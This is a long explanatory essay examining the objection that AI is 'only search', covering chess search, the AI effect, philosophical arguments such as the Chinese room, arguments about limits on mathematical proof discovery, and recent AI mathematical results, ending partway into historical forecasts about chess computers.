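# The objection that AI is "only search": its history, its record as a prediction, and its effect on how AI capabilities are judged

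## What search is and what the objection claims

Search is one of the oldest methods in artificial intelligence (AI). A program searches when it finds an answer by generating candidates, step by step or whole, and testing or scoring them. Chess programs choose their moves this way, and many of the systems that now prove theorems also use search. Since the first chess programs, critics have responded to such successes by saying that the machine "only searches", meaning that it runs through possibilities without understanding anything.

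Kakos makes a typical version of the objection in *Chess AI does not know chess*, a self-published essay from 2024. Kakos grants that computers can beat any human player, but complains that the best chess program finds its moves "without having any knowledge of any chess principle whatsoever". How much weight this deserves depends on what search involves and exactly what the critic is claiming.

### A small search

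A simple search problem is to get from 1 to 11 by either adding 3 or doubling at each move. The current number is the state. The branching factor is the number of moves available at each point (here two), the depth is the number of moves made so far, and the test for success is whether the number equals 11. The first move leads to 4 or 2. After three moves there are eight possible sequences, and only one (1, 4, 8, 11) passes the test. All the sequences, drawn as branches from the starting point, form a search tree.

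Brute-force search tries candidates with little or no guidance about which are promising. In this puzzle it computes at most 14 numbers, which is easy. Guided search uses rules or a trained network to decide which branches to explore and to judge how good a position is. A simple rule here would be to take whichever move lands closer to 11, which finds the answer after computing only six numbers. But guidance can also miss a solution. If the goal is 10, the same rule picks 8 over 7 at the second move, because 8 is closer, and so misses both of the three-move routes that work (1, 4, 7, 10 and 1, 2, 5, 10).

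The puzzle is easy only because it is short. With b options at each of d steps, there are b^d sequences, so two options give about a million sequences after 20 steps and about 10^30 after 100. This exponential growth is called the combinatorial explosion.

### Chess and the size of the tree

In a typical chess position the player to move has about 35 legal moves, and a game of 40 moves a side has 80 turns. That makes 35^80, or roughly 10^123, lines of play. The mathematician Claude Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, did much the same sum with about 30 moves a turn and some rounding, and got 10^120. Shannon reckoned that a machine working out one line every microsecond would need over 10^90 years to choose its first move. (This was generous to the machine: the division comes to about 10^106.)

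Since no computer can follow the lines to the end, a chess program must stop early and use a scoring function to estimate who stands better. Shannon's example gives 9 points for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn. It takes off half a point for each pawn with a structural weakness, adds a tenth of a point for each legal move available, and subtracts the opponent's total. The score means little in the middle of an exchange, when White has just taken a queen and Black is about to take one back, so Shannon wanted the program to apply it only in quiet positions.

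The program then works backwards from the scores, assuming that each side picks the move that is best for itself. In Shannon's example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each, so there are nine positions to score. Black's best replies leave White with a score of +1 after the first move, −7 after the second and −6 after the third, so White plays the first move.

Some of that work is unnecessary. Suppose the program has scored White's first move at +1, and the first reply it examines to the second move scores −7. It can skip the other two replies, because Black can already hold White to −7 and White has a better move. Skipping branches that cannot affect the choice is called pruning, and this form, alpha-beta pruning, gives the same result as the full calculation. If the program happens to examine the best moves first, it scores five positions here instead of nine.

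With b moves a turn and an even depth of d turns, alpha-beta examines at best 2b^(d/2) − 1 final positions instead of b^d. That is about twice the square root of the full number. For a search three moves deep on each side, with 30 options a turn, the full tree has 729 million final positions and the best case has 53,999. For a whole game, 10^123 shrinks to about 10^62, which is still far too many to search. The best case also depends on trying good moves first, and trying them in the worst order saves nothing, so even this exact method needs some guidance.

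Shannon did not have alpha-beta and looked for savings elsewhere. What Shannon called a "type A" program examines every move to a fixed depth, guided only by its scoring function. Shannon expected it to be slow and weak. At a microsecond per position, looking three moves ahead would take more than 16 minutes. A "type B" program follows forcing lines further and drops moves that look pointless. Evidence from human players supported this design. Adriaan de Groot had asked chess masters to think aloud over a position, and one considered only 44 positions before choosing a move. Shannon still thought that type B relied too much on "brute force", and sketched another kind of program that would recognise standard patterns as masters do.

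Type B remained the favourite until the 1970s, when faster computers and more efficient brute-force methods put type A ahead, as the Chess Programming Wiki's *Claude Shannon* recounts. Most programs today are closer to type A, with some of type B's selectivity. Part of the reason is a calculation that Kakos repeats. If a program's shortlist contains the best move 95% of the time, the program will consider the best move on every turn in fewer than 13% of 40-move games.

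### Why guidance matters

Guidance matters more as the chain of steps gets longer. For example, a proof might have 100 steps, with ten options at each step and only one of them right.

| Chance of the right choice at each step | How often the whole proof comes out right |
|---|---|
| 10% (blind guessing) | once in 10^100 attempts |
| 90% | once in about 38,000 attempts |
| 95% | once in about 170 attempts |
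| 99% | about once in 3 attempts |

The 95% guide is no better than the one that proved inadequate for the selective chess programs, but mistakes do less harm in a search for a proof. A chess player cannot take back a bad move, whereas someone looking for a proof can discard a failed attempt and start again, provided there is a reliable way to tell a correct proof from a flawed one. With 500 attempts, the 95% guide has about a 95% chance of producing at least one correct proof. Blind guessing would not find one in any number of attempts that a computer could make.

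The calculation is oversimplified, because real theorems usually have many proofs, and a guide that goes wrong at one step may well go wrong at the next for the same reason. But it does show that "it just tried a lot of possibilities" leaves out the most informative fact, which is how many it tried.

Drawing many answers from a language model is search in this sense. The model assigns a probability to each possible next fragment of text, a program picks one at random according to those probabilities, and the process repeats until the answer is complete. Each finished answer is one path through an enormous tree of possible texts, and the model's probabilities guide the search. Anyone who draws 500 answers and keeps one that passes a test is generating and testing whole candidates. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. A reasoning model, which is a language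 model trained to write out long intermediate work before answering, can also search within a single answer by trying an approach, finding a fault and going back. Producing a single answer with no alternatives and no test is not search.

In mathematics the test can be a proof checker such as Lean, a program that accepts a proof only if every step follows. The Brief (2026), a digest of research papers, describes an agent in which language models propose proof strategies and Lean verifies the steps. The agent solved nine open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős and proved 44 open conjectures from an encyclopedia of integer sequences, at a cost of hundreds of dollars per problem. The title of the paper on the agent includes the words "Formal Proof Search".

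### Search in early AI

The founders of the field used the word just as freely. Alan Turing designed a chess program in 1947 and tested it by hand with paper and pencil, according to the Computer History Museum's *Early Theorists*. A year later, in his report "Intelligent Machinery", Turing suggested that intellectual activity consists mainly of various kinds of search. He also counted evolution as a search for combinations of genes, with survival as the test. The report probably had little influence on the first arguments about machine intelligence because, as the roboticist Rodney Brooks notes, it was not published until 1970.

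If Turing was right, "it only searches" is not by itself a reason to deny that a machine thinks. The critic must also identify a difference between the machine's search and a person's. Shannon anticipated the argument but did not settle it. Most people agreed that skilful chess required thinking, so a machine that played it would force them either to admit that thinking could be mechanical or "to further restrict our concept of 'thinking'".

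### Four claims in one phrase

People who say "only search" may be asserting any of four things, and each calls for different evidence.

One claim, the mechanism claim, is that the system found its answer by generating and testing candidates. Engineers can check this by reading the code, counting the candidates, or switching the search off and measuring how far performance drops. The claim is often true, but it is often vague because it covers both brute-force and guided search. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue and Google DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo both searched, but with very different guidance.

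The same vagueness affects discussion of the Jacobian conjecture, an 87-year-old conjecture about when a calculation made of polynomials has a polynomial inverse. Anthropic's model Claude Fable refuted it in July 2026 with a counterexample. Schneier on Security's *No, AI Doesn't Mean the End of Mathematics* (2026) says the model seems to have combined learned intuition with extensive computational search. The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* reports that the mathematician Terence Tao thought it "highly unlikely" that brute force had located the counterexample. Both can be right if the search was guided. Loose vocabulary makes such cases look more contentious than they are. For example, benn's essay *Brute intelligence* describes agents that test dozens or hundreds of "educated hypotheses" and calls this a new form of brute force, although brute force tests candidates without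 that kind of guidance.

The no-understanding claim is that a system that works this way does not understand what it is doing. No evidence can bear on this until somebody says what understanding would consist of. Kakos's criterion is whether the program chooses its moves by chess principles such as control of the centre, and he concludes that AlphaZero, DeepMind's chess program, fails it. (The essay relies partly on a chatbot's incorrect answer that AlphaZero learned from a collection of past games. It learned by playing against itself.) But a program might have acquired something equivalent to a principle without any programmer writing it in. More wins would not show whether it had, so researchers would have to examine its internal workings or test it on unfamiliar positions where a grasp of the principle would make a difference.

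The ceiling claim is that a system working this way will fail at some stated kind of task. Only this reading makes a prediction, so it is the only one that can turn out wrong when a machine does something new. To be worth testing, it has to name the task, and preferably a date or an amount of computing power. Its best support is the combinatorial explosion. Shannon's 1950 calculation is still a good argument that nobody will build a perfect chess player by enumerating every line. However, the calculation concerns brute force. To extend it to guided search, the critic would also have to show that no sufficiently good guide exists. The proof example suggests how much a guide can matter, since the guide accounts for the entire difference between 10^100 attempts and 170.

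A critic who makes the worth claim accepts that the result is correct but holds that it teaches people little because of how the machine found it. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports an analogy that Blumberg, a commentator on the Jacobian result, drew for Mashable. If Moses came down from the mountain with a tablet reading "Cancer can be cured", Blumberg argued, nobody would be satisfied, because "You want to learn something from the answer." The idea is older than the machines, and Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, opens with a version of it, a remark by the mathematician Bill Thurston that the product of mathematics is clarity and understanding, and not theorems by themselves. De Toffoli and Duede (2026), in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, go further and make insight for human readers part of the definition of a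 proof. The worth claim can be tested by looking at what people do with a result afterwards, for example whether they extract a method from it that works elsewhere. Someone can accept the claim and still expect machines to settle every open conjecture.

The argument goes wrong when a critic proves one of these claims and treats another as proven. A critic can use a log showing that a program examined a billion positions to prove the mechanism claim, but not to prove that the program understands nothing, still less that it will fail at the next task.

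### The AI effect

The AI effect is the tendency to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it. One reason people give is that the machine's method is "only search". Pamela McCorduck wrote in 1979 that each time somebody got a computer to do something new, such as play good checkers, "there was a chorus of critics to say, but that's not thinking". The quotation researcher Garson O'Toole includes the line in a collection of such sayings with their dates (*Quote*, 2024).

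The best-known version comes from the computer scientist Larry Tesler, and most people misquote it. Douglas Hofstadter printed it in 1979 as "AI is whatever hasn't been done yet". Tesler, in *CV*, dates the remark to about 1970 and gives the wording as "Intelligence is whatever machines haven't done yet". Hofstadter's version is about which problems are labelled AI, and a research field may sensibly drop a problem once it has a routine solution. Tesler was talking about people who define humanity by its supposedly unique intelligence, and who therefore have to deny that anything a machine or an animal can do is intelligence.

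Brooks emphasized explanation, saying, "Every time we figure out a piece of it, it stops being magical" (quoted in Prospect's *There's more to AI than meets the eye*, 2002). Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, had made a related diagnosis in *Why People Think Computers Can't*. Minsky thought most people believe that creativity needs a gift nobody can explain and that whatever a machine does has an explanation, so they conclude that no machine can create. If this is what drives the AI effect, search has no special part in it, because any mechanism would disappoint people once they could see it.

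Critics can also have a more respectable reason for reclassifying a task. Minsky defined AI as the science of making machines do tasks that would require intelligence if people did them. Hernández-Orallo (2016), in *AI Evaluation*, points out that machines have often solved such tasks without anything like full intelligence, and that people then stop treating them as AI problems. A critic who says "I thought chess needed intelligence, and I was wrong" may simply have learned something about chess. Hernández-Orallo adds that it would be unfair to deny that some current systems, especially those that learn, show some intelligent behaviour. The correction starts to look like evasion when the same critic makes it after every success and never says what would count as intelligence.

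### Memorisation and next-word prediction

Critics often conflate this objection with two others. One is "only memorisation", which means that the system is repeating a stored answer. Shannon considered a machine of this kind, a dictionary listing the right move for every chess position, and rejected it because there are roughly 10^43 positions. Memorisation and search are nearly opposites, since a system that already has the answer does not need to look for it. To test for memorisation, researchers check whether the answer or something close to it was in the training data, and then try the system on new problems. People who call a chatbot "just a search engine" because it found a forgotten paper are making this kind of complaint, even though they use the word "search".

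"Only next-word prediction" is an objection to language models in particular. It holds that a model trained to continue text only produces likely continuations. The objection doesn't apply to a chess program, but it does apply to a language model that gives a single answer without searching among alternatives. Its slogan is "stochastic parrots", a phrase from 2021. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) used the phrase as a joke when Anthropic's models proved that famous conjecture about prime numbers, and then had to add a note for readers who had taken it at face value. A system in which a language model proposes steps and Lean checks them attracts both objections. Its defenders can answer that it searches as well as predicting words, but search is what the "only search" objection criticizes.

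## Does searching rule out understanding or set a ceiling?

Two of the four claims have defenders who argue from principle rather than from how particular machines perform. Several philosophers have argued that a machine that only follows rules, or only goes through possibilities, cannot understand anything. Logicians have argued that finding proofs is so hard in general that computers will never make it much easier. These arguments need separate treatment because a machine could solve every problem it was given without understanding anything.

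### The Chinese room

The best-known argument against machine understanding, made in Searle's *Minds, Brains, and Programs* (1980), does not depend on search. The paper responded to work at Yale on a program that answered questions about short stories. Given a story in which a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out without paying, the program could answer that he did not eat it, although the story never says so. Some AI researchers held that such a program literally understood the story.

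Searle imagines a man who knows no Chinese, locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a rulebook in English. The rules tell him how to match symbols to other symbols by their shapes. People outside pass in more symbols, and he follows the rules to pass symbols back. Unknown to him, he has received a story and questions about it, and nobody could tell his answers from a native speaker's. He still understands no Chinese. Searle concludes that a computer running the same program understands nothing either, because it has nothing that the man lacks.

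The conclusion would be the same whatever program the rulebook contained. The man could carry out a chess search with pencil and paper, as Turing did, or follow a program that never searches. A critic who relies on this argument therefore has no reason to object to search in particular.

The usual reply is that the man is only part of a system that includes the rulebook and the symbols, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and do everything in his head. The whole system would then be inside him, and he would still not understand Chinese. He also says the reply begs the question, because the only evidence that the system understands is the quality of its answers.

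The complaint is fair, but the argument also has a gap. In the original version, Searle infers that the whole room doesn't understand Chinese because the man doesn't. Inferences from a part to the whole often fail. For example, no single neuron understands English, though the person does. In the memorised version, he infers that nothing inside the man understands Chinese because the man doesn't, but people are unaware of most of what goes on inside them. To close the gap, Searle needs his further view that brains produce understanding through causal powers that no program supplies by itself. He assumes this view, and the thought experiment does not establish it.

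Even if the Chinese room argument works, it doesn't support a ceiling on what machines can do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* describes the argument's aim as showing that digital computers cannot understand language or think, "now or in the future". But the argument assumes that the man in the room gives perfect answers, so a critic who cites it to predict that a machine will fail at some task has dropped that assumption.

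### A machine that looks up its answers

A year later the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, described a machine that sounds closer to the "only search" objection, because it finds its replies in a tree. He was arguing against the view that anything able to reply sensibly to whatever people type is intelligent. He imagined programmers writing one sensible reply to everything a judge could type first, then one to everything the judge could type next, and so on for an hour's conversation. The machine follows the branch that matches the judge's words and prints the stored reply. It would never say anything foolish, but Block wrote that it has "the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of every remark in advance.

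He supports this with a chess example. Jones plays two grandmasters at once and does brilliantly against both. He copies each grandmaster's moves in his game against the other, so the grandmasters are in effect playing each other. Once people know this, they stop taking his results as evidence of his intelligence.

Block calls this version a "tree-searcher", but it does not search in the sense used here, because it neither generates candidates nor tests them. It is the conversational equivalent of the dictionary of chess positions that Shannon considered and rejected. A program that works out a move none of its programmers foresaw is different, and Block allows for this. He writes that if engineers gave a machine general mechanisms for learning and solving problems, it could have intelligence of its own.

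The example does help critics, because if two systems could give the same replies and only one of them be intelligent, it is reasonable to ask how a system works before crediting it with understanding. But Block does not say which kinds of processing count as intelligent. He thinks his machine lacks a certain "richness", perhaps to do with abstract principles of learning and problem solving, and admits he wishes he could say more.

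The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block himself estimates that if there are 10^15 meaningful sentences of 20 words, and an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, there are 10^1500 possible conversations, far more than there are particles in the universe. He replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a definition of intelligence. That is a good answer for his purpose, but it also means we can learn little about real systems from the example, since a real system that can converse sensibly about anything for an hour cannot be using a complete table.

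The computer scientist Drew McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, disputes even the logical point. Suppose an automatic procedure for speeding up programs turned a model of a human mind into a giant table. Nobody would have thought up the replies. The table would be an optimised version of the original program, and McDermott argues that anyone who credits the original with mental states should credit the table too. This assumes that the conversion preserves whatever made the original intelligent, and one could answer that all the thinking took place while the procedure was filling in the table. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, another reply to Block, attributes the machine's lack of intelligence to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processes.

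### Zeroing in and counting out

In the 1960s, the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made an argument directly about search in his report *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*. He examined a transcript of a chess player thinking aloud. The player noticed that an opposing rook was undefended, which Dreyfus called "zeroing in", and then went through ways of exploiting this move by move, which he called "counting out". Dreyfus agreed that computers could count out. But he thought that human players zero in through a background awareness of the whole position, which makes the promising area stand out without their checking the other areas one by one. He argued that a machine can only count out and so faces the full combinatorial explosion, and he made pessimistic forecasts about chess programs on that basis.

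Dreyfus described human players well. The master in de Groot's study considered only 44 positions, and so must have picked them out by some means other than counting. The computer scientists Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, whose programs were among Dreyfus's main targets, agreed. In 1976 they noted that the strongest players seldom explore more than a hundred branches, and estimated that playing at master level may require remembering about 50,000 patterns on the board.

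Newell and Simon put search at the centre of intelligence. Their heuristic search hypothesis is that any system that works by manipulating symbols, including a person, solves problems by generating possible solutions and modifying them until one passes a test. They generalised from twenty years of experience with programs and experiments on people, and did not claim to have proved the hypothesis.

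On this view, intelligence reduces the search needed to solve a problem, so searching more does not make a system more intelligent. A problem is hard because a solver that knew nothing useful would need an enormous search to solve it. In a line that Block quotes, Newell and Simon said that the task of intelligence is to prevent an "exponential explosion of search".

In algebra, for example, one could solve 7x + 3 = 4x + 15 by trying numbers until one worked. A better method is to subtract 4x and 3 from both sides, then divide by 3, which gives x = 4. Newell and Simon counted this as search too, but with a tree that never branches, because at each step the solver compares the current equation with the form of the answer and removes a difference.

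A harder example is a chessboard with two diagonally opposite corners cut off. Can 31 dominoes, each covering two adjacent squares, cover the 62 squares that remain? Trying every arrangement would take a very long time. But the missing corners are the same colour, so 32 squares of one colour remain and only 30 of the other. Every domino covers one square of each colour, so the answer is no. Newell and Simon said a program that discovered this argument would deserve high marks for intelligence. They suspected that finding it might itself involve a search through different ways of representing the problem, but admitted that researchers had hardly begun to study how such a search would work.

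Both sides therefore agreed that good players zero in, but disagreed about whether a machine could. Dreyfus had reason to say that the programs of the 1960s could not, but his conclusion requires that no program ever could, and his observations of people do not support that. A trained network that picks out a few promising moves before the program examines any of them does what Dreyfus thought only people could do, even if it works differently.

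Newell and Simon also had to assume that intelligence is a matter of solving problems with limited resources. Searle rejects this assumption and singles out their earlier claim that computers have the same kind of cognition as people. If understanding is something more than performance, even a very efficient search does not guarantee it.

### Steps that look blind

McDermott had also defended search in 1997, a few days after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov. *How Intelligent is Deep Blue?* (McDermott, 1997) opens with his admission that, after Kasparov won the previous year's match, he had told his introductory AI class it would be many years before computers could challenge the best players.

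He agreed with the critics that Deep Blue was not intelligent, but he thought they had the wrong reason. Deep Blue could win a game of chess but could not pick up a chess piece or talk about the game afterwards. Intelligence seems to require breadth, and Deep Blue was too narrow. (By the end of the essay he is willing to call it a "little bit" intelligent.)

The critics said Deep Blue lacked intelligence because it searched through millions of possibilities "blindly". McDermott replied that any real explanation of intelligence has to break it down into smaller steps that are not themselves intelligent, because an intelligent step would still need explaining. The workings of a truly intelligent computer would therefore look just as blind as Deep Blue's. Presumably the brain's would too, since no single operation of a neuron shows any intelligence.

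When people told him that grandmasters do not examine 200 million move sequences a second, he asked how they knew. He thought they were probably right but were relying on what grandmasters are aware of, and people are unaware of nearly everything their minds do. Suppose a grandmaster's skill comes mostly from comparing the current position with 10,000 others he has studied. The right match "just occurs" to him, and people call this insight. If a computer did the same, anyone could watch it laboriously check the 10,000 positions, and the insight would seem to disappear.

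This is a good reply to the argument that a system made of blind steps cannot understand. Anyone who accepts that argument must conclude that brains do not understand either, or claim, like Searle, that brains have some power that programs lack. But the reply does not show that Deep Blue understood chess. McDermott also makes the stronger claim that if a grandmaster's unconscious method produces intelligent results, and a laborious computer version produces much the same ones, the computer's results count as intelligent too. Block's table would be a counterexample if it is as mindless as it looks, so defending the stronger claim requires something like McDermott's later reply to Block.

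A critic can still say that Deep Blue lacked something grandmasters have, but must then say what it was. Breadth of ability is a reasonable candidate, and it has nothing to do with search.

### The proof discovery problem

The most careful case for a ceiling concerns mathematics. Dean and Naibo (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Inherent Mathematical Difficulty*, accept that AI will help with calculating, checking proofs and suggesting conjectures. But they argue that settling open questions will remain difficult for computers, for essentially the same reason it is difficult for people.

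They begin by treating all open questions as instances of one problem. They choose rules of logic and a set of axioms strong enough for ordinary mathematics, such as the standard axioms of set theory. The proof discovery problem is to decide whether a given statement follows from those axioms. Like the problem of deciding whether a number is prime, it has infinitely many cases, and the aim is to find one method that handles all of them.

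The argument then has three premises. The first is that proof discovery is a central goal of mathematics, and that the theoretical difficulty of the general problem accurately measures how hard that goal is. The second is that the problem is extremely difficult by that measure. The third is that no computer people could build and use can solve arbitrary instances of a problem that difficult. Dean and Naibo conclude that AI will not make proof discovery substantially easier.

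The second premise rests on well-established theorems. Work by Kurt Gödel, Alonzo Church and Turing in the 1930s implies that the proof discovery problem is undecidable, meaning that no program can stop with the right answer for every statement. A program can list every proof, shortest first, and it will eventually reach a proof of any statement that has one. But if a statement has no proof, the program may run forever, and the user has no general way to know when to give up.

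Restricting the problem to simpler parts of mathematics makes it decidable, but often still impractical to solve. Presburger arithmetic covers addition of whole numbers but not multiplication, and a program can decide whether any statement in it is true. But Michael Fischer and Michael Rabin proved in 1974 that any such program needs more than 2^(2^(cn)) steps for some statements of length n, once n is large enough, where c is a fixed positive number. When cn is 10, that is about 10^308 steps.

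Even the logic of "and", "or" and "not" contains a problem with no known fast method. A formula with n variables has 2^n possible assignments of true and false, and the satisfiability problem, or SAT, is to decide whether any of them makes the formula true. SAT is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for SAT would give a fast method for every problem whose solutions are quick to check. A method is fast in this sense if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's length. Most experts believe that no fast method for SAT exists, but nobody has proved it. Whether one exists is the P versus NP question.

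### What the early AI results had in common

Computers had still managed to settle some open questions by 2024, and Dean and Naibo look closely at three cases.

In the 1990s William McCune's program EQP solved the Robbins problem, an old question about whether a short list of axioms is enough to define Boolean algebra. A human mathematician had already reduced the problem to whether two expressions with a certain property exist. EQP ran for eight days and made about 2.6 million attempts at rewriting expressions to find them, along with a 13-line derivation.

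The next case concerns Pythagorean triples such as 3, 4, 5, where the squares of the first two numbers add up to the square of the third. The problem is whether some triple must be all one colour if every whole number is coloured red or blue. In 2016 Marijn Heule and colleagues used a SAT-solving program to show that the numbers up to 7,824 can be coloured without such a triple, but the numbers up to 7,825 cannot. Their formula for 7,825 had 3,745 variables, which gives about 10^1127 possible assignments. The proof took up more than 200 terabytes.

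The last is FunSearch, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes short programs and an automatic scorer keeps the best ones. It found 512 points in an eight-dimensional grid with no three in a line, beating the previous record of 496. The search took about 2.5 million rounds, although the grid has more than 10^1975 possible sets of points.

Dean and Naibo say that in each of these successes the program used brute-force search and the result had low logical complexity, by which they mean that it was a Σ⁰₁ ("sigma-zero-one") statement. A Σ⁰₁ statement is a claim that some finite object has a property a computer can check, so one example proves it. A Π⁰₁ ("pi-zero-one") statement is a claim that every number has some checkable property. One counterexample refutes it, but no number of successful checks can prove it. A Π⁰₂ statement is a claim that for every number there is another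 that stands in some checkable relation to it, and a single example can neither prove nor refute it.

| Statement | Form | Can one finite example prove it? | Can one finite example refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to some number, every red-blue colouring contains a one-colour Pythagorean triple | Σ⁰₁ | Yes (7,825) | No |
| Every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes (the Goldbach conjecture) | Π⁰₁ | No | Yes |
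| There are infinitely many pairs of primes that differ by 2 (the twin prime conjecture) | Π⁰₂ | No | No |

Many of the famous open questions are Π⁰₁ or more complex. The machines had succeeded on the kind of statement where search ought to work, and Dean and Naibo gave reasons to expect similar successes in future. The refutation of the Jacobian conjecture in July 2026 fits this pattern because it was a counterexample.

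Dean and Naibo's point about brute force is weaker, because they use the term very broadly. They apply it to any refinement of generating and testing that is general-purpose and takes too many steps for a person to follow. That includes FunSearch, although its language model and scorer guided it to a record after trying a tiny fraction of the possibilities. Dean and Naibo doubt that the model understood anything about the problem, since its training had nothing specifically to do with that problem. But they report that random changes to the programs failed to find the same kind of object, as did a different language model. The guidance clearly mattered, and they end by asking whether anyone can explain why it worked or whether it was just good luck.

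### Worst cases and typical cases

The argument's main flaw is its assumption that the difficulty of the general problem measures the difficulty of the questions mathematicians ask. Undecidability rules out a single method that works for every statement, but it doesn't determine how hard any particular statement is to settle. For any single yes-or-no question, either a program that just prints "yes" or one that just prints "no" gives the right answer, and the hard part is knowing which. A machine could even settle every question mathematicians ever pose in print and still fail on others, as undecidability requires.

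Gaps like this between the worst case and the cases people care about are common. One of Dean and Naibo's own examples is testing whether a number of the form 2^m − 1 is prime, which has long been much easier than testing an arbitrary number. The Pythagorean triples result is another example. Nobody knows a fast method for SAT in general, but a program handled a formula of 3,745 variables because that formula had structure the program could exploit.

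Dean and Naibo acknowledge this problem. They ask whether "naturally occurring" open questions are easier or harder than the average statement, and say they know of no systematic attempt to find out, although Rabin drew attention to the issue in 1974. Their argument therefore lacks support on the point it most depends on.

The theorems also apply to people as much as to machines, unless human mathematicians can do something that no computer can. These limits did not stop people from proving Fermat's Last Theorem, so they cannot by themselves stop a machine from proving something comparable. To show that machines have a lower ceiling than people, a critic needs some other reason to think that people are, and will remain, better at finding proofs.

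Dean and Naibo observe that mathematicians have usually settled long-standing questions by drawing analogies, borrowing methods from distant fields or inventing new theories. Évariste Galois, for example, used groups of permutations to show that there is no general formula for solving equations of the fifth degree. The automated systems of 2024 did not seem to work this way. That was a reasonable observation about the systems of the time, but no theorem implies that later ones would be the same.

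### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis is a good test because it was on Dean and Naibo's own list of high-profile open questions. It is about the zeros of a function connected with the distribution of prime numbers, but it has an equivalent Π⁰₁ form. In a version found by Jeffrey Lagarias, σ(n) is the sum of all the numbers that divide n, and H(n) is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/n. The Riemann hypothesis is true if and only if, for every whole number n from 1 upwards,

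σ(n) ≤ H(n) + exp(H(n)) × ln(H(n)).

For n = 12 the left side is 28 and the right side is about 28.32. A computer could disprove the hypothesis by finding one value of n for which the inequality fails, but it could not prove the hypothesis by checking values, however many it checked.

Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that on November 20, 2026 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with the company's model Claude. The next day, Williams reports, other mathematicians confirmed that several proof checkers accepted it. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem about fluid flow, which is also on the list. Dean and Naibo had not ruled out such a result, but they had written that it might be "a long way off". One came about two years later, and the Riemann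 proof is outside the class of results they had described.

A possible reply is that "there is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis" is itself a Σ⁰₁ statement, as Dean and Naibo point out, because a proof is a finite object that a computer can check. But if this makes the Riemann hypothesis low in complexity, it does the same for everything that has a proof, and the category no longer helps predict what machines will fail to do.

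They could also say that the proof, at 17 million lines, looks like the product of brute force. Nobody has a readable version, and according to *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* (Romero, 2026), Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages. But the length of a proof does not show how anyone found it. Even with only two options for each line, there would be more than 10^5,000,000 possible proofs of that length, so blind search could not have worked. A search could succeed only by dividing the proof into parts small enough to find separately, and choosing the right parts takes a great deal of guidance.

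A better reply is that a person helped. By Alpöge's account, as summarised in MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he guided the search from a simpler setting to one where two ideas might work together, and Claude made a crucial suggestion late on. So the case does not show that a machine could have found the proof alone. However, the thesis was that applying AI, even as a mathematician's collaborator, would not substantially reduce the difficulty of settling open questions, and that is hard to maintain about a problem that had been open for 167 years.

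Finally, Dean and Naibo could point out that the proof discovery problem is still undecidable. That would remain true even if machines settled every open question on every list, so it doesn't help predict where their progress will stop.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Another result from late 2026 might seem to undermine the theorems. The Exponential Time Hypothesis held that the number of steps needed to solve the hardest cases of 3-SAT grows exponentially with the number of variables. 3-SAT is the version of SAT in which the formula is a list of conditions with at most three variables each. In October 2026 OpenAI's AI refuted the hypothesis with a machine-checked proof, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow described in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. Anthropic published its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT*. The 2^o(n) in the title means that the exponent grows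 more slowly than the number of variables, n.

This can greatly reduce the number of steps without making the problem easy. For 10,000 variables, a method that took 2^√n steps would need about 10^30 steps, while one that took 2^n would need about 10^3010. But 2^√n still grows faster than any fixed power of n, so such a method would not settle P versus NP, which remains open.

Dean and Naibo's argument doesn't depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis. The undecidability results and the bound for Presburger arithmetic are theorems that don't rely on unproved assumptions about SAT, and the refutation doesn't affect the proof that SAT is NP-complete. Their claim that SAT is intractable rests on the belief that P and NP are different, which is a weaker assumption than the refuted hypothesis. The only thing now out of date is their passing remark that nobody knew a method for SAT that was better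 than exponential in the worst case.

The refutation does show a way for AI to make a problem easier that Dean and Naibo did not discuss. They considered whether AI might overcome the usual barriers to computation, but concentrated on parallel processing and argued that real hardware can do only a limited amount of it. The new method is a better algorithm for ordinary computers. No algorithm can get around undecidability or the Presburger bound, but a good enough one would remove the difficulty of SAT, and the evidence that none exists is less convincing now that a closely related belief has turned out to be false. The refutation also took more than searching for a finite example, because proving that the algorithm works meant proving something about every possible formula.

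## Written forecasts about chess and Go

Chess and Go are a convenient test of the ceiling claim because a match ends with a score and forecasts about board games sometimes have a deadline, which arguments from principle seldom have. Between 1957 and 2016, computer scientists, philosophers and players put on record when a machine would beat the best people, or why none ever would. Enthusiasts' and critics' forecasts should be scored the same way, for example by counting the years between the deadline (or the date of the forecast, if it had no deadline) and the machine's win.

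### The ten-year forecast

On 14 November 1957 Herbert Simon gave a banquet address to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. He had prepared it with Allen Newell, and they published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (1958). They predicted that "within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. They also predicted that in the same ten years a computer would prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired, and that most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs.

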